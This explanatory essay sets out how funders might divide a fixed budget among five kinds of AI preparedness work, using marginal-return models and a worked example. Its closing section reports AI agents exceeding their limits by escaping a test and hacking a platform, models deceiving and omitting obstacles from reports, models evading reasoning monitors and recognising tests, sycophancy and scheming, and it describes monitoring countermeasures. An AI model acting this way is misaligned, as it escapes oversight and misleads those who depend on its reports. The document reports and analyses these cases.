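# Dividing a fixed budget among AI preparedness activities

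## Five kinds of preparedness work and the organisations that pay for them

AI preparedness is work done now so that advanced AI systems cause less harm and more benefit when they arrive. It ranges from laboratory research on the systems to talks between governments. Foundations, public bodies and AI companies pay for it, and each has more good proposals than it can fund.

The choice has become pressing because AI is advancing quickly. AI companies now use their own systems to build the next ones. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and hacked the platform Hugging Face. A House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), raised the incident with Britain's AI minister. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has since warned that AI capabilities could grow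 faster than people's ability to oversee them, and that no reliable evidence shows today's safety techniques will be adequate for much stronger systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute added that it remained "highly uncertain".

### What the money buys

**Alignment research** is technical work to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to test whether they do. It aims to prevent misalignment, which Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias the model absorbed in training. Its example is a model that gives confident answers that pass human checking, even though it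 has learned enough to tell that they are wrong.

The paper sets out two lines of defence. Developers first try to train an aligned model by finding better ways to judge its output, partly with the help of other AI systems, and using those judgements to correct it. In case that fails, they also limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, as a company would with an employee it does not trust. Most of the cost is skilled people and computing, so a researcher's year is a natural unit for budgeting. When the UK government opened a £5 million fund for AI security research in March 2025, it offered up to £200,000 per project, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. The maximum grant would pay one researcher for a year, with some money left for computing.

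**Scenario planning** means working out several possible futures in detail to see which decisions hold up in each. Some of this work consists of writing scenarios. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that a policy should have to hold up in a concrete scenario. The paper tests the idea of making AI developers legally liable for harm in an imagined 2027, in which an American company has a system that speeds up its research fiftyfold, cannot tell whether the system is aligned, and has a Chinese rival two months behind. Liability law might have stopped some risky releases earlier, but it is hard to see what it would do at that point.

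The other common product is the tabletop exercise, in which officials play through a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each put fifteen to twenty senior officials in the role of cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional, government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with the same abilities, few safeguards, and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that anyone could download, and the officials lost whatever leverage they had over the developer. They also spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed a threshold beforehand. It is useful to discover this in a rehearsal, and the exercises take little time. Girven, of the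 research organisation RAND, counts 52 runs of such two-hour exercises in about a year, totalling just over 1,400 player hours, or about thirteen players a session. It is less clear whether the lessons last. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that writes AI scenarios for policymakers, regards the method as fairly new to this kind of governance.

**Economic transition work** covers measuring AI's effects on jobs and income, and helping workers and institutions adjust to them. The simplest example is a labour-market survey, in which interviewers regularly ask the same employers and workers about hiring, pay and tasks. Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, give a reason to add new surveys to the existing ones. If AI creates value as cheap digital goods rather than higher wages, income statistics will miss it. Their programme at the OpenAI Foundation, the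 nonprofit tied to OpenAI, also covers direct help, such as wage insurance, which replaces part of a worker's lost pay. The programme includes designs for a world in which wages make up much less of national income, such as public wealth funds. A funder could spend almost any amount of money on wage insurance, because it pays people directly rather than informing a decision as a survey does.

**Governance** consists of the laws, standards, company policies and public bodies that decide how AI is built and used. Some writers, such as Allan Dafoe in a 2020 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use the word more broadly to cover how humanity can best navigate the whole transition to advanced AI, which would include most of the other activities here. Funding for governance in the narrower sense can pay for a legislative drafting team, a few lawyers and technical staff who turn a principle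 such as "companies must report serious incidents" into a text that specifies what counts as serious, who reports to whom, how soon, and what happens to a company that doesn't report.

**International engagement** means talks, agreements and shared technical work on AI between countries. American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in September 2026, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges as candid and constructive, as such accounts usually do. Within days, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The direct costs of a dialogue are small, mainly travel, interpreters and advisers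 who can explain what an AI incident is. The main constraint is whether both governments are willing to take part, and more funding does little to change that.

The five kinds of work overlap. For example, testing a model before release is alignment research when it checks whether the model does as its developers intend, and governance when a regulator acts on the result. The list also omits some work, notably defences against particular threats such as engineered diseases and cyberattacks, which some funders treat as a large part of preparing for AI.

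### Opportunity cost and diminishing returns

A fixed budget is a sum that the people dividing it cannot increase. Every dollar has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of that dollar. In an example from Econlib's *Definitions and Basics*, the opportunity cost of an evening at the cinema is the money you spend there plus the pleasure of the book you would otherwise have read.

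Suppose a foundation has $10 million and receives five proposals, one for each activity, at $4 million apiece. Even if each would do far more than $4 million worth of good, the foundation can pay for only two. To decide whether to fund the labour-market survey, it therefore has to compare the survey with the other four proposals, not just show that the survey is worth its price.

Much writing about AI preparedness lists activities without saying how to divide money among them. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba says that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that the OpenAI Foundation now regards alignment as "only one part of the puzzle". That may well be right, and it is a reason to consider other activities, but it doesn't establish how much money, if any, should move from alignment to them.

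Diminishing returns also complicate the comparison, because each additional dollar spent on an activity does less than the one before. A sensible funder pays for the best people and projects first, so later money goes to weaker ones or repeats earlier work. In a country that has no survey of AI and employment, the first one may change what ministers believe, and a second can check its results. A fifth would add little and take up employers' time.

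The next dollar may therefore do more good in a lesser activity whose best work is still unfunded than in the most important activity, if others have already paid for the best work there. But returns can rise at first, because half a survey may be too small to show anything and one lawyer can't do the work of a drafting team. They may begin to fall only after a project reaches a workable size.

### A foundation, a government institute and an AI company

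The same five proposals look different depending on whose desk they land on.

US law limits what foundations can fund, and the strictest rules apply to private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. They owe a tax on anything they spend to influence legislation. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) guide *Private foundation taxable expenditures* also lists as taxable certain grants to individuals for travel or study, and grants to organisations other than public charities unless the foundation takes formal responsibility for how the recipient spends the money. According to an older IRS manual, private foundations cannot opt for the test that allows other charities some lobbying.

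A private foundation may pay the drafting team to study how other countries handle incident reports, because the IRS exempts nonpartisan research. It may also pay for public discussion of the broad problem if, under the IRS's *Taxable expenditures* guidance, the discussion does not address the merits of a specific bill. According to the IRS, it may pay for technical advice to a legislative committee if the committee requests the advice in writing and in its own name, and the answer is available to every member. If the team urges legislators to vote for the bill, the foundation owes tax.

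Big donors get round this by using several legal forms at once. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists a public charity, donor-advised funds, a private foundation and an "action fund", which American law allows to lobby. Other donors give through an ordinary company, which may spend without limit to influence legislation. The Capital Research Center, a conservative critic of large philanthropy, pointed this out when the Arnold family moved its giving into such a company.

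A foundation's main advantage is freedom. It doesn't need votes or customers, so it can fund work that will interest nobody for ten years, or work that embarrasses governments and companies, though a foundation tied to an AI company is less free to do the latter. But few people can correct a foundation when it is wrong. For example, the company that employs Coefficient Giving's grantmakers has a four-person board, and two of its members are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple whose fortune funds much of the giving.

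A government institute has official standing but much less freedom to redirect its money. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before the public can use them, does its own research on alignment and makes grants to outside researchers. The prime minister quoted its warning about oversight to a parliamentary committee, and a foundation's report could not count on that kind of attention. But ministers decide what the institute is for and how much it gets. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced extra money for the institute and, separately, money to study AI's effect on jobs. If the institute's director came to believe that the jobs work was worth more, the director could tell a minister but could not transfer any of the institute's money to it.

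Ministers in turn answer to Parliament. In the House of Commons letter about the July incident, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, gave the AI minister two weeks to explain, among other things, whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. The question matters to the institute because its early access to models depends on working closely with those companies. In the exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran, officials felt the lack of independent expertise because they had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks.

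Of the three kinds of organisation, only an AI company can change the system itself. It decides how to train a model, what the model may access, who monitors it and when to release it. It is also free to lobby, and its directors may fund any of the five activities that they can justify to the owners. It is less able to address harms that no single company causes. Shah and colleagues set aside what they call structural risks, which are harms that arise among many people, organisations and AI systems and that none of them could have prevented alone. They do so partly because a developer is badly placed to build the norms and institutions needed to address these risks. They call technical work "only half of the picture" and worry that competition could lower safety standards. A company that funds governance work is also paying to shape rules that will bind it, so outsiders will give its advice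 less weight.

### Total, split and projects

People who argue about preparedness budgets are often answering different questions: how large the total should be, how to divide it among activities, and which projects to pay for within each part.

Public research budgets quite clearly separate dividing the total among broad categories from choosing individual grants. In a letter to a committee of the UK Parliament, a minister sorts £86 billion for research and development over several years into three "buckets", including more than £14 billion for curiosity-driven research and £8 billion for government priorities. Other people decide later which laboratory gets which grant.

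It is easy to mistake evidence about one of these questions for evidence about another. The claim that the world spends far too little on AI risk is about total spending, so it gives no reason to prefer alignment research to diplomacy. A failed retraining course is a bad project, but it is evidence against economic transition work as a whole only if the better courses fail too.

Organisations divide the budget among activities before choosing projects, using rough estimates of what each activity's staff will find to fund, and revise the split when the estimates turn out wrong. In principle, they could instead rank the projects from all activities in one list and fund them in order until the money runs out. Hardly any can do this, because judging a machine learning proposal takes different staff from judging one in labour economics, and those staff need to know roughly how much they can spend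 before they start looking.

The choice of projects also depends on where a funder thinks the value of research lies. In his Future of Humanity Institute essay, Dafoe guesses that about 80 per cent of the value of governance research comes from the people it trains and the standing and contacts they gain, rather than from the findings. He gives no data for this estimate. A funder who believed it would still consider the proposed research, but would care much more about who was going to do it.

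### Which goal the split serves

An organisation needs to decide what it wants before it can rank the five activities. It may want to lower the risk of catastrophe, to limit the economic harm from a rapid change in work, or to spread the benefits of AI to people who would otherwise miss them. A wage insurance pilot does well at limiting economic harm but looks weak at lowering the risk of catastrophe, and the reverse is true of research on monitoring a deceptive model.

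Dafoe's essay shows that people who all want to prevent catastrophe can still rank these activities very differently, depending on how they expect AI to develop. Those who expect a single system to become vastly more capable than people, quickly and soon, have reason to concentrate on AI safety and on the few groups likely to build it. Spending more widely makes sense for those who expect AI to spread as electricity did and reshape labour, war and politics. On that view, job losses and inequality are also risk factors because they could weaken governments just when they need to be competent, so economic transition work becomes a higher priority even for someone whose only goal is survival. Dafoe gives weight to both pictures and wants a broad portfolio. He concedes that this makes setting priorities harder, since a funder who gives some weight to almost everything can rule out very little.

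## Comparing what the next dollar buys

A funder that has chosen a goal still has to work out each of the five activities' marginal return, which is how far the next dollar spent there would advance that goal. This is different from the average return on money already spent there. Nobody can measure marginal return directly for something like alignment research, so funders usually break it into parts that are easier to estimate.

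### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A common breakdown into importance, tractability and neglectedness goes back to the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, its co-founder Karnofsky (2013) was looking for causes that received unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and the chance of progress. A year later, Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* named three criteria. Importance is how much good a small, medium or large policy victory would do. Tractability is the chance of winning one. Crowdedness, which later writers reversed and called neglectedness, is how much of the existing advocacy pushes for similar goals.

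Karnofsky meant these as guides to judgement. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns them into ratios. The organisation, which advises people on their careers, calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", but the idea is the same:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
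- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra dollar. For example, suppose solving a whole problem would do 1,000 units of good, or 10 units for each per cent solved. If 1 per cent more resources would solve 0.1 per cent of the problem, and the world already spends $50 million a year on it, then an extra $1 million is a 2 per cent increase and does 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units of good.

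The multiplication is true by definition. It becomes a claim about the world only with an assumption about how tractability changes as spending grows. The simplest assumption is that tractability stays constant. If w is importance times tractability and S is total spending on the problem, the marginal return is then w/S. The total good done grows as w × ln(S), where ln is the natural logarithm, so every doubling of spending does the same amount of good. In a $50 million field, the first doubling costs $50 million and the second costs $100 million.

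A theoretical argument supports this pattern. Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, considered a one-off problem that is solved once total spending reaches some threshold, when nobody knows the threshold to within a factor of ten. We should then think the threshold as likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million as between $100 million and $1 billion, so each doubling of spending adds the same chance of success.

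*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) uses this model to value the next dollar at kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the money spent so far and k measures how easy the problem looks. B, z and k correspond, in order, to importance, neglectedness and tractability, although Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce those factors.

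In the model, k is p/ln(y/z), where z is the money spent so far and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches some larger sum y. Errors in p therefore matter more than errors in y. If y is 100 times z, the logarithm is 4.6, and if y is 10,000 times z, it is 9.2, so a hundredfold error about the difficulty changes k only by a factor of two. But k is proportional to p, so a hundredfold error in p changes k a hundredfold, and if the problem is impossible, both are zero.

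Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) also puts more weight on importance than the organisation did a decade ago, and somewhat less on tractability, because the organisation has learned from experience that causes that look stuck in their second year may be making progress by their fifth.

### The equal-marginal rule

A foundation that funds both a labour-market survey and a legislative drafting team should move a dollar from the survey to the team if it would do more good there. As more money moves, the survey's marginal return rises and the team's falls, until the two are equal. The same argument applies to any pair of funded activities, so at the best split they all have the same marginal return. An unfunded activity can have a lower one, because it has no money to take away.

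Let V(x) be the good done by spending x on an activity. The foundation wants to maximize the sum of the five V's, with the five x's adding up to its budget and none negative. When returns diminish, the best split makes the slope of V equal to a common number λ (lambda) for every funded activity and no higher than λ for the rest. λ is also the good that one more dollar in the budget would do, so a funder can accept projects that do more good per dollar than λ and reject those that do less.

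Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* describes how the rule is applied in global health. Staff convert better health and higher incomes into one unit, the benefit of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A grant normally has to produce about 2,000 of these units per dollar, or roughly a year of healthy life for every $50. If one fund has too few grants above that bar and another has too many, the organisation can shift money between them until the "last dollar" does about as much good in both.

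The bar for funding depends on how much money is available. In November 2025, GiveWell would fund programmes that did at least eight times as much good per dollar as its benchmark. By May 2026, it had lowered the bar to six times, and it lists an increase in expected funding among the reasons it may lower its bar (GiveWell, 2026).

AI preparedness has no equivalent of the year of healthy life, but funders can still apply the rule to people's judgements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains how twelve advisers helped the donor Jaan Tallinn divide about $20 million, much of it for AI safety. For each applicant, an adviser drew up a marginal utility function, which gives the value of granting that applicant each additional dollar. Tallinn specified similar functions for how much to defer to each adviser. Advisers therefore had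 to state how quickly the value of funding an applicant falls as the grant grows, which a score out of ten leaves out.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a funder has a budget of 100 and assumes logarithmic returns, so the good done in each activity is w × ln(own spending + others' spending). The weight w determines how much doubling the total spending on that activity would be worth. The funder gives alignment research a weight of 40, governance 25, economic transition work and international engagement 15 each, and scenario planning 5.

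If nobody else spends anything, the marginal return in each activity is its weight divided by the funder's own spending. The returns are equal across activities when spending is proportional to the weights. Since the weights add up to 100, each activity's weight is also its percentage share of the budget.

Now suppose that others spend 150 on alignment research, 10 on scenario planning, 250 on economic transition work, 80 on governance and 20 on international engagement. The funder's first unit of money does the most good in international engagement, where it earns 15/20 = 0.75. The funder can find the best split by starting there and working down:

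1. After 10 units, the return in international engagement has fallen to 0.5, which matches scenario planning (5/10). The funder now pays for both.
2. After 34 units, both returns have fallen to 0.31, and governance (25/80) joins them.
3. After 59 units, all three have fallen to 0.27, and alignment research (40/150) joins.
4. The remaining 41 units bring the four returns down to 0.24. Economic transition work never gets any money, because its first unit would earn only 15/250 = 0.06.

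Dividing total funding by total weight is a quick way to check the result. The four funded activities will receive 360 in total, 100 from the funder and 260 from others. Their weights add up to 85, so each point of weight gets 360/85 = 4.235. Alignment research should therefore end up with 40 × 4.235 = 169. Others already supply 150, so the funder adds 19.

In the last column of the table, others still spend 250 on economic work, but only 25 of that is relevant to advanced AI. All five activities now get money, so the total is 385 and the weights add up to 100. Each point of weight therefore gets 3.85.

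| Activity | Weight | Others' spending | Return on first unit | Split if others spend nothing | Split given others' spending | Split if only 25 of the economic spending counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 40 | 150 | 0.27 | 40 | 19 | 4 |
| Scenario planning | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Economic transition work | 15 | 250 | 0.06 | 15 | 0 | 33 |
| Governance | 25 | 80 | 0.31 | 25 | 26 | 16 |
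| International engagement | 15 | 20 | 0.75 | 15 | 44 | 38 |

Because of what others already spend, the activity with the largest weight gets 19 or even 4, while one with a much smaller weight gets around 40. If the funder ignored that spending and split the money by weight, it would achieve about 16 per cent less than the best split would.

The formula treats the activities as independent, although a safety test is worth more if a regulator can act on the result. It also allows the funder to triple the money in international engagement without checking whether anyone could use it.

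### What counts as existing spending

Economic transition work gets either nothing or a third of the budget, depending only on which existing spending the funder counts. There is a case for either choice, because governments spend large sums on job centres, retraining and labour statistics mostly without advanced AI in mind, but some of that spending would help if AI changed work quickly.

80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort, by people consciously working on a problem, from indirect effort, which helps without being aimed at the problem. In its example, few researchers study how to prevent the causes of ageing, but most of the progress probably comes from the far larger sums spent on biomedical research in general. It usually counts only direct effort and then lowers the tractability score, because people doing indirect work will already have tried many of the promising ideas.

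The second step is easy to forget. Suppose the other 225 of economic spending is as useful as the 25 aimed at AI. A funder who counts only the 25 must then cut the weight from 15 to 1.5, so the first unit still earns 0.06 and the activity still gets nothing. The figure of 33 is right only if the general spending has left the best AI-specific work undone. A funder could learn quite a lot about whether it has by asking a labour ministry what its surveys already cover. In the example, economic work gets some money if less than about 64 of the 250 counts.

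Counting too little is also a worse mistake than counting too much. A funder who counts only 25 when all 250 is relevant loses about 19 per cent of the good it could have done, compared with about 12 per cent for one who counts all 250 when only 25 is relevant.

Spending on alignment research is just as hard to count. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) notes that foundations, governments and AI companies all pay for it, with no common standard for judging its safety value. People still dispute how much interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, contributes to safety. Much of what a company reports as alignment spending may be for work it would do anyway to make its product behave well. If only 50 of the 150 in alignment spending in the example counted, and all 250 of the economic spending did, alignment research would get 70 instead of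 19, and governance would get nothing.

How broadly each activity is defined also affects the comparison. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing will likewise look more neglected than "governance", but a fair comparison would be with something equally narrow, such as a single reporting law.

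Another problem with governance is that opponents also spend money, for example when a company lobbies against incident reports. This lobbying makes the field less tractable, but it does not count toward crowdedness as Karnofsky defines it, because his definition covers only advocacy for similar goals.

Finally, a funder has to choose whether to compare activities by total spending to date or by current annual spending. In Cotton-Barratt's model with a single funder, the relevant figure is the total to date. If others will go on spending R a year whatever the funder does, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year, so the relevant figure is current spending. Two activities with the same current budget can have very different totals. The total is three times the current year's spending if spending has grown steadily by 50 per cent a year, and 21 times if it has grown by 5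 per cent.

### How returns actually fall

Logarithmic returns are a starting point for people who know little about a field, and some data support them. In an essay on whole fields of research, Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly level while spending on finding them has grown exponentially, as expected under logarithmic returns. But this decline in productivity could have other causes, and none of the evidence comes from AI governance or diplomacy.

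The theory of logarithmic returns does not hold at the start and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt derives it for areas with many separate problems that vary in difficulty by several factors of ten, and where no single discovery is far more important than the rest. Alignment research might not meet the last condition if one method solved most of the problem. For new fields, Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors, which is faster than logarithmic growth. Counting good researchers is a doubtful way to measure progress, but several kinds of preparedness work are new enough for the finding to matter.

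The best split would change a lot if returns in the worked example followed a square root instead of a logarithm, with the same return on the first unit in each activity and all 250 of the economic spending counted. Returns would fall more slowly, so the funder could put more into the best activities before others became better options. The best split would give 86 to international engagement, 14 to scenario planning and nothing to the rest. A funder who wrongly assumed logarithms and chose the split of 19, 11, 0, 26 and 44 would still achieve 91 per cent of the possible benefit, so the shape of returns affects the best split much more than it affects how much good the chosen split does.

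Some work doesn't fit either curve. Cotton-Barratt contrasts problems of unknown difficulty with repeating a known task, such as giving a laptop to every child. Wage insurance is closer to repeating a known task. Once a scheme exists, the thousandth payment helps its recipient about as much as the first, so returns stay level over a wide range of spending. Designing the scheme is different, so a funder should probably give design and payment separate curves.

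It would be a mistake to pretend to know how hard a problem is. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives open questions in AI alignment and some policy changes as cases where a single estimate of difficulty should be treated with caution.

The less sure people are about how much effort a problem needs, the smaller the chance that their own contribution will be the one that solves it. Someone who believes that alignment will take exactly 200 units of money, and sees that others have spent 150, will greatly overrate the next 50.

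Smooth curves also don't account for projects that must be funded whole or not at all. Suppose the budget of 100 represents the foundation with $10 million and five proposals at $4 million each, so each proposal costs 40. With all the economic spending counted, a grant of 40 produces 16.5 units of good in international engagement, 10.1 in governance, 9.5 in alignment research, 8.0 in scenario planning and 2.2 in economic transition work. The foundation should fund the first two, which leaves 20 unspent. Scenario planning had the second-best return on its first unit, but it comes fourth here because a grant of 40 would make a tiny field five times as large.

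When projects differ in price, even ranking them by good done per dollar can miss the best combination. Suppose the $10 million foundation is considering one project that costs $6 million and does 12 units of good, and two that each cost $5 million and do 9 units. The first does the most good per dollar, but funding it leaves only $4 million, which is too little for either of the others. Funding the two smaller projects instead does 18 units of good. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker who must choose which items to pack under a weight limit.

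Lumps matter less as budgets grow. If a funder works down the ranked list and stops at the first project it can't afford, it falls short of the best selection by no more than the value of that project. That could be half the good a small foundation does, but it is a minor loss for one that makes two hundred grants. Funders can also share a large project or pay for it in stages. 80,000 Hours thinks rising returns are more common within single organisations than across whole problem areas. This suggests using smooth curves to divide the budget among activities and checking for lumps when choosing projects.

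### Why others stay away, and how they react

A field may be neglected because sensible people have looked at it and given up. 80,000 Hours says that ageing is neglected partly because many scientists think it is very hard to solve. In the worked example, international engagement gets the most money largely because others spend so little on it, and they may spend little because governments won't negotiate.

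The formula can account for this in principle with a lower weight, but the funder has to know why the field is neglected. Neglect is a good sign if other people don't value the benefit or can't capture it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the second reason applies to exploratory AI safety research. A company that pays for it bears the whole cost up front, while its rivals can use many of the results, so companies will tend to do too little. The argument is weaker for routine improvements to established techniques, which the paper says make up much of safety research.

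Donors have also overlooked some fields despite known remedies. Coefficient Giving reports that lead poisoning kills more than 1.5 million people a year but attracted only $10–15 million in annual philanthropic funding before 2024. After a study found lead in turmeric in Bangladesh and the authorities acted, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30 per cent. This shows that a neglected problem can still be solvable, though a funder is likely to publicise the cases that make its own choices look good.

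Past failures are also hard to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality. When an approach fails, the idea may have been bad or the problem may be hard. A bad idea is a reason to try another approach, but a hard problem makes every approach less likely to succeed. A funder faces the same uncertainty when a round of talks on AI stalls.

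Other funders may also change their plans in response to this funder's grants. Cotton-Barratt assumes in the calculation that they won't, but acknowledges that they might give either more or less. A grant may convince them that a field is worthwhile, or that it no longer needs their money. Cotton-Barratt expects little reaction in the very short term and perhaps some withdrawal in the long term, but offers no data.

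In the worked example, suppose that for every unit the funder puts into international engagement, others withdraw half a unit and spend it on something useless. The funder's best contribution then falls from 44 to 27. If each unit instead attracts an extra half unit that would otherwise have done no good, the best contribution rises from 44 to 49. Withdrawal does less harm if the others move their money to something nearly as valuable, so a funder should ask both how much money would be displaced and where it would go.

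Two funders who act at the same time can also put too much into one activity. If a second funder with a budget of 100 ran the same calculation on the same day, the two would together put 87 into international engagement. With a joint plan, they would put in 61 and spend most of the other 26 on alignment research.

Some funders try to influence how other donors react. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) introduced pledges to match outside donations to a recipient, which give other donors a reason to add money. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists grants beyond those Tallinn would fund, so that other donors can fund them.

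### How much the weights can bear

Nobody can measure whether alignment research deserves a weight of 40 and governance 25. After investigating many policy causes, Karnofsky thought his team could distinguish enormously important causes from reasonably important ones and from fairly unimportant ones, but could say little more with confidence. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, and treats a gap of three points or less, a factor of up to about 32, as a close call. In the worked example, the best first unit of money does 12.5 times as much good as the worst, so by that standard all the differences in the table are close calls.

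Advisers who follow the same procedure can also reach very different answers. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, the main group of advisers recommended $71,000 for the AI Futures Project. A second group, which had a special interest in freedom and less than a third of the main group's budget, recommended $352,000. A third group, concerned with fairness, recommended nothing. Some of this gap reflects the groups' different values rather than error, but a single set of weights would have hidden the disagreement.

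Rough numbers make assumptions visible, but a better reason to use them is that moderate errors in the weights do little damage. Suppose the true weight on alignment research is 50 rather than 40, with all the economic spending counted. Its best share of the budget doubles, from 19 to 39. A funder that stayed at 19 would lose less than 2 per cent of the good it could do, because marginal returns are almost equal near the best split, so moving money among the activities changes little. If the true weight were 80, the loss would be about 16 per cent. A funder should therefore focus on errors of a factor of two or more, including errors about what others already pay for, rather than on whether a weight should be 40 or 45.

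This defence fails when people disagree about what to count as good. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving describes trying to compare help for animals with help for people. Under most exchange rates between the two, all the money goes to one side, and a small change in the rate can move it all to the other. His organisation uses shared units within each area of its work, but divides its overall budget by how much weight it gives each underlying set of values.

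## What is known about the results of research, policy, diplomacy and job programmes

The weights in the worked example are invented. To set real ones, a funder has to find out what money spent on each activity has achieved, and the quality of the evidence varies enormously. Economists have tested job programmes for decades with randomised trials, in which a lottery decides who gets help, so any large later difference between the two groups probably comes from the help. Treaties can't be assigned by lottery, so a funder of diplomacy has to work from case histories and estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the money. The same is true for much of governance and alignment research. Scenario planning has to be judged by whether it changes anyone's decision.

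### Alignment research that changed a model or a release

The clearest sign that alignment research has reduced a risk is a company changing or withholding a model because of a test result. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had also become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence is useful when a model stays within its limits, but it becomes dangerous when the model exceeds them.

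The tests kept a worse model off the market, but it is harder to work out how much safer this made anyone. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to the company's own safety report, reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new model is about level with the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. So customers got a model roughly as well aligned as the one they already had.

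GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks flat scores mean that OpenAI is falling behind on alignment, because tests become more misleading and alignment gets harder as models improve. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is a good reason not to take flat scores as a sign that alignment is keeping up.

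Alignment methods can also go partly unused until an accident makes them urgent. OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning before its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, but concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and extended monitoring to all such training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects staff to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly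 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors.

A funder who had paid for monitoring research two years earlier would have seen far fewer results by June than by August. It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the research and how much to the accident. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), a statement by OpenAI's head of global affairs, says that by September the company was also requiring Astra models to pass an alignment test before wider internal use. OpenAI still paused training of its most advanced models again later that month, after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without permission.

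Some cases from 2025 have simpler causes. In April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A few of the company's testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users had rated it well. This is a rare example of what can happen when a model is released without the relevant test. The following month, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic released a later version after more training.

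Apollo's part matters to a foundation because a foundation can pay for outside testers but can't pay OpenAI's staff to hold back a product. Outside testers, however, can only advise. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it. A funder who agrees has to discount the value of a good test by the chance that the company ignores the result.

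In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) taught two OpenAI models to reason about a short set of rules against covert action before acting. Covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, fell from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the other. This roughly thirtyfold fall would be a large return on a research budget if it held outside the laboratory. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that models behave better when they think they are being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

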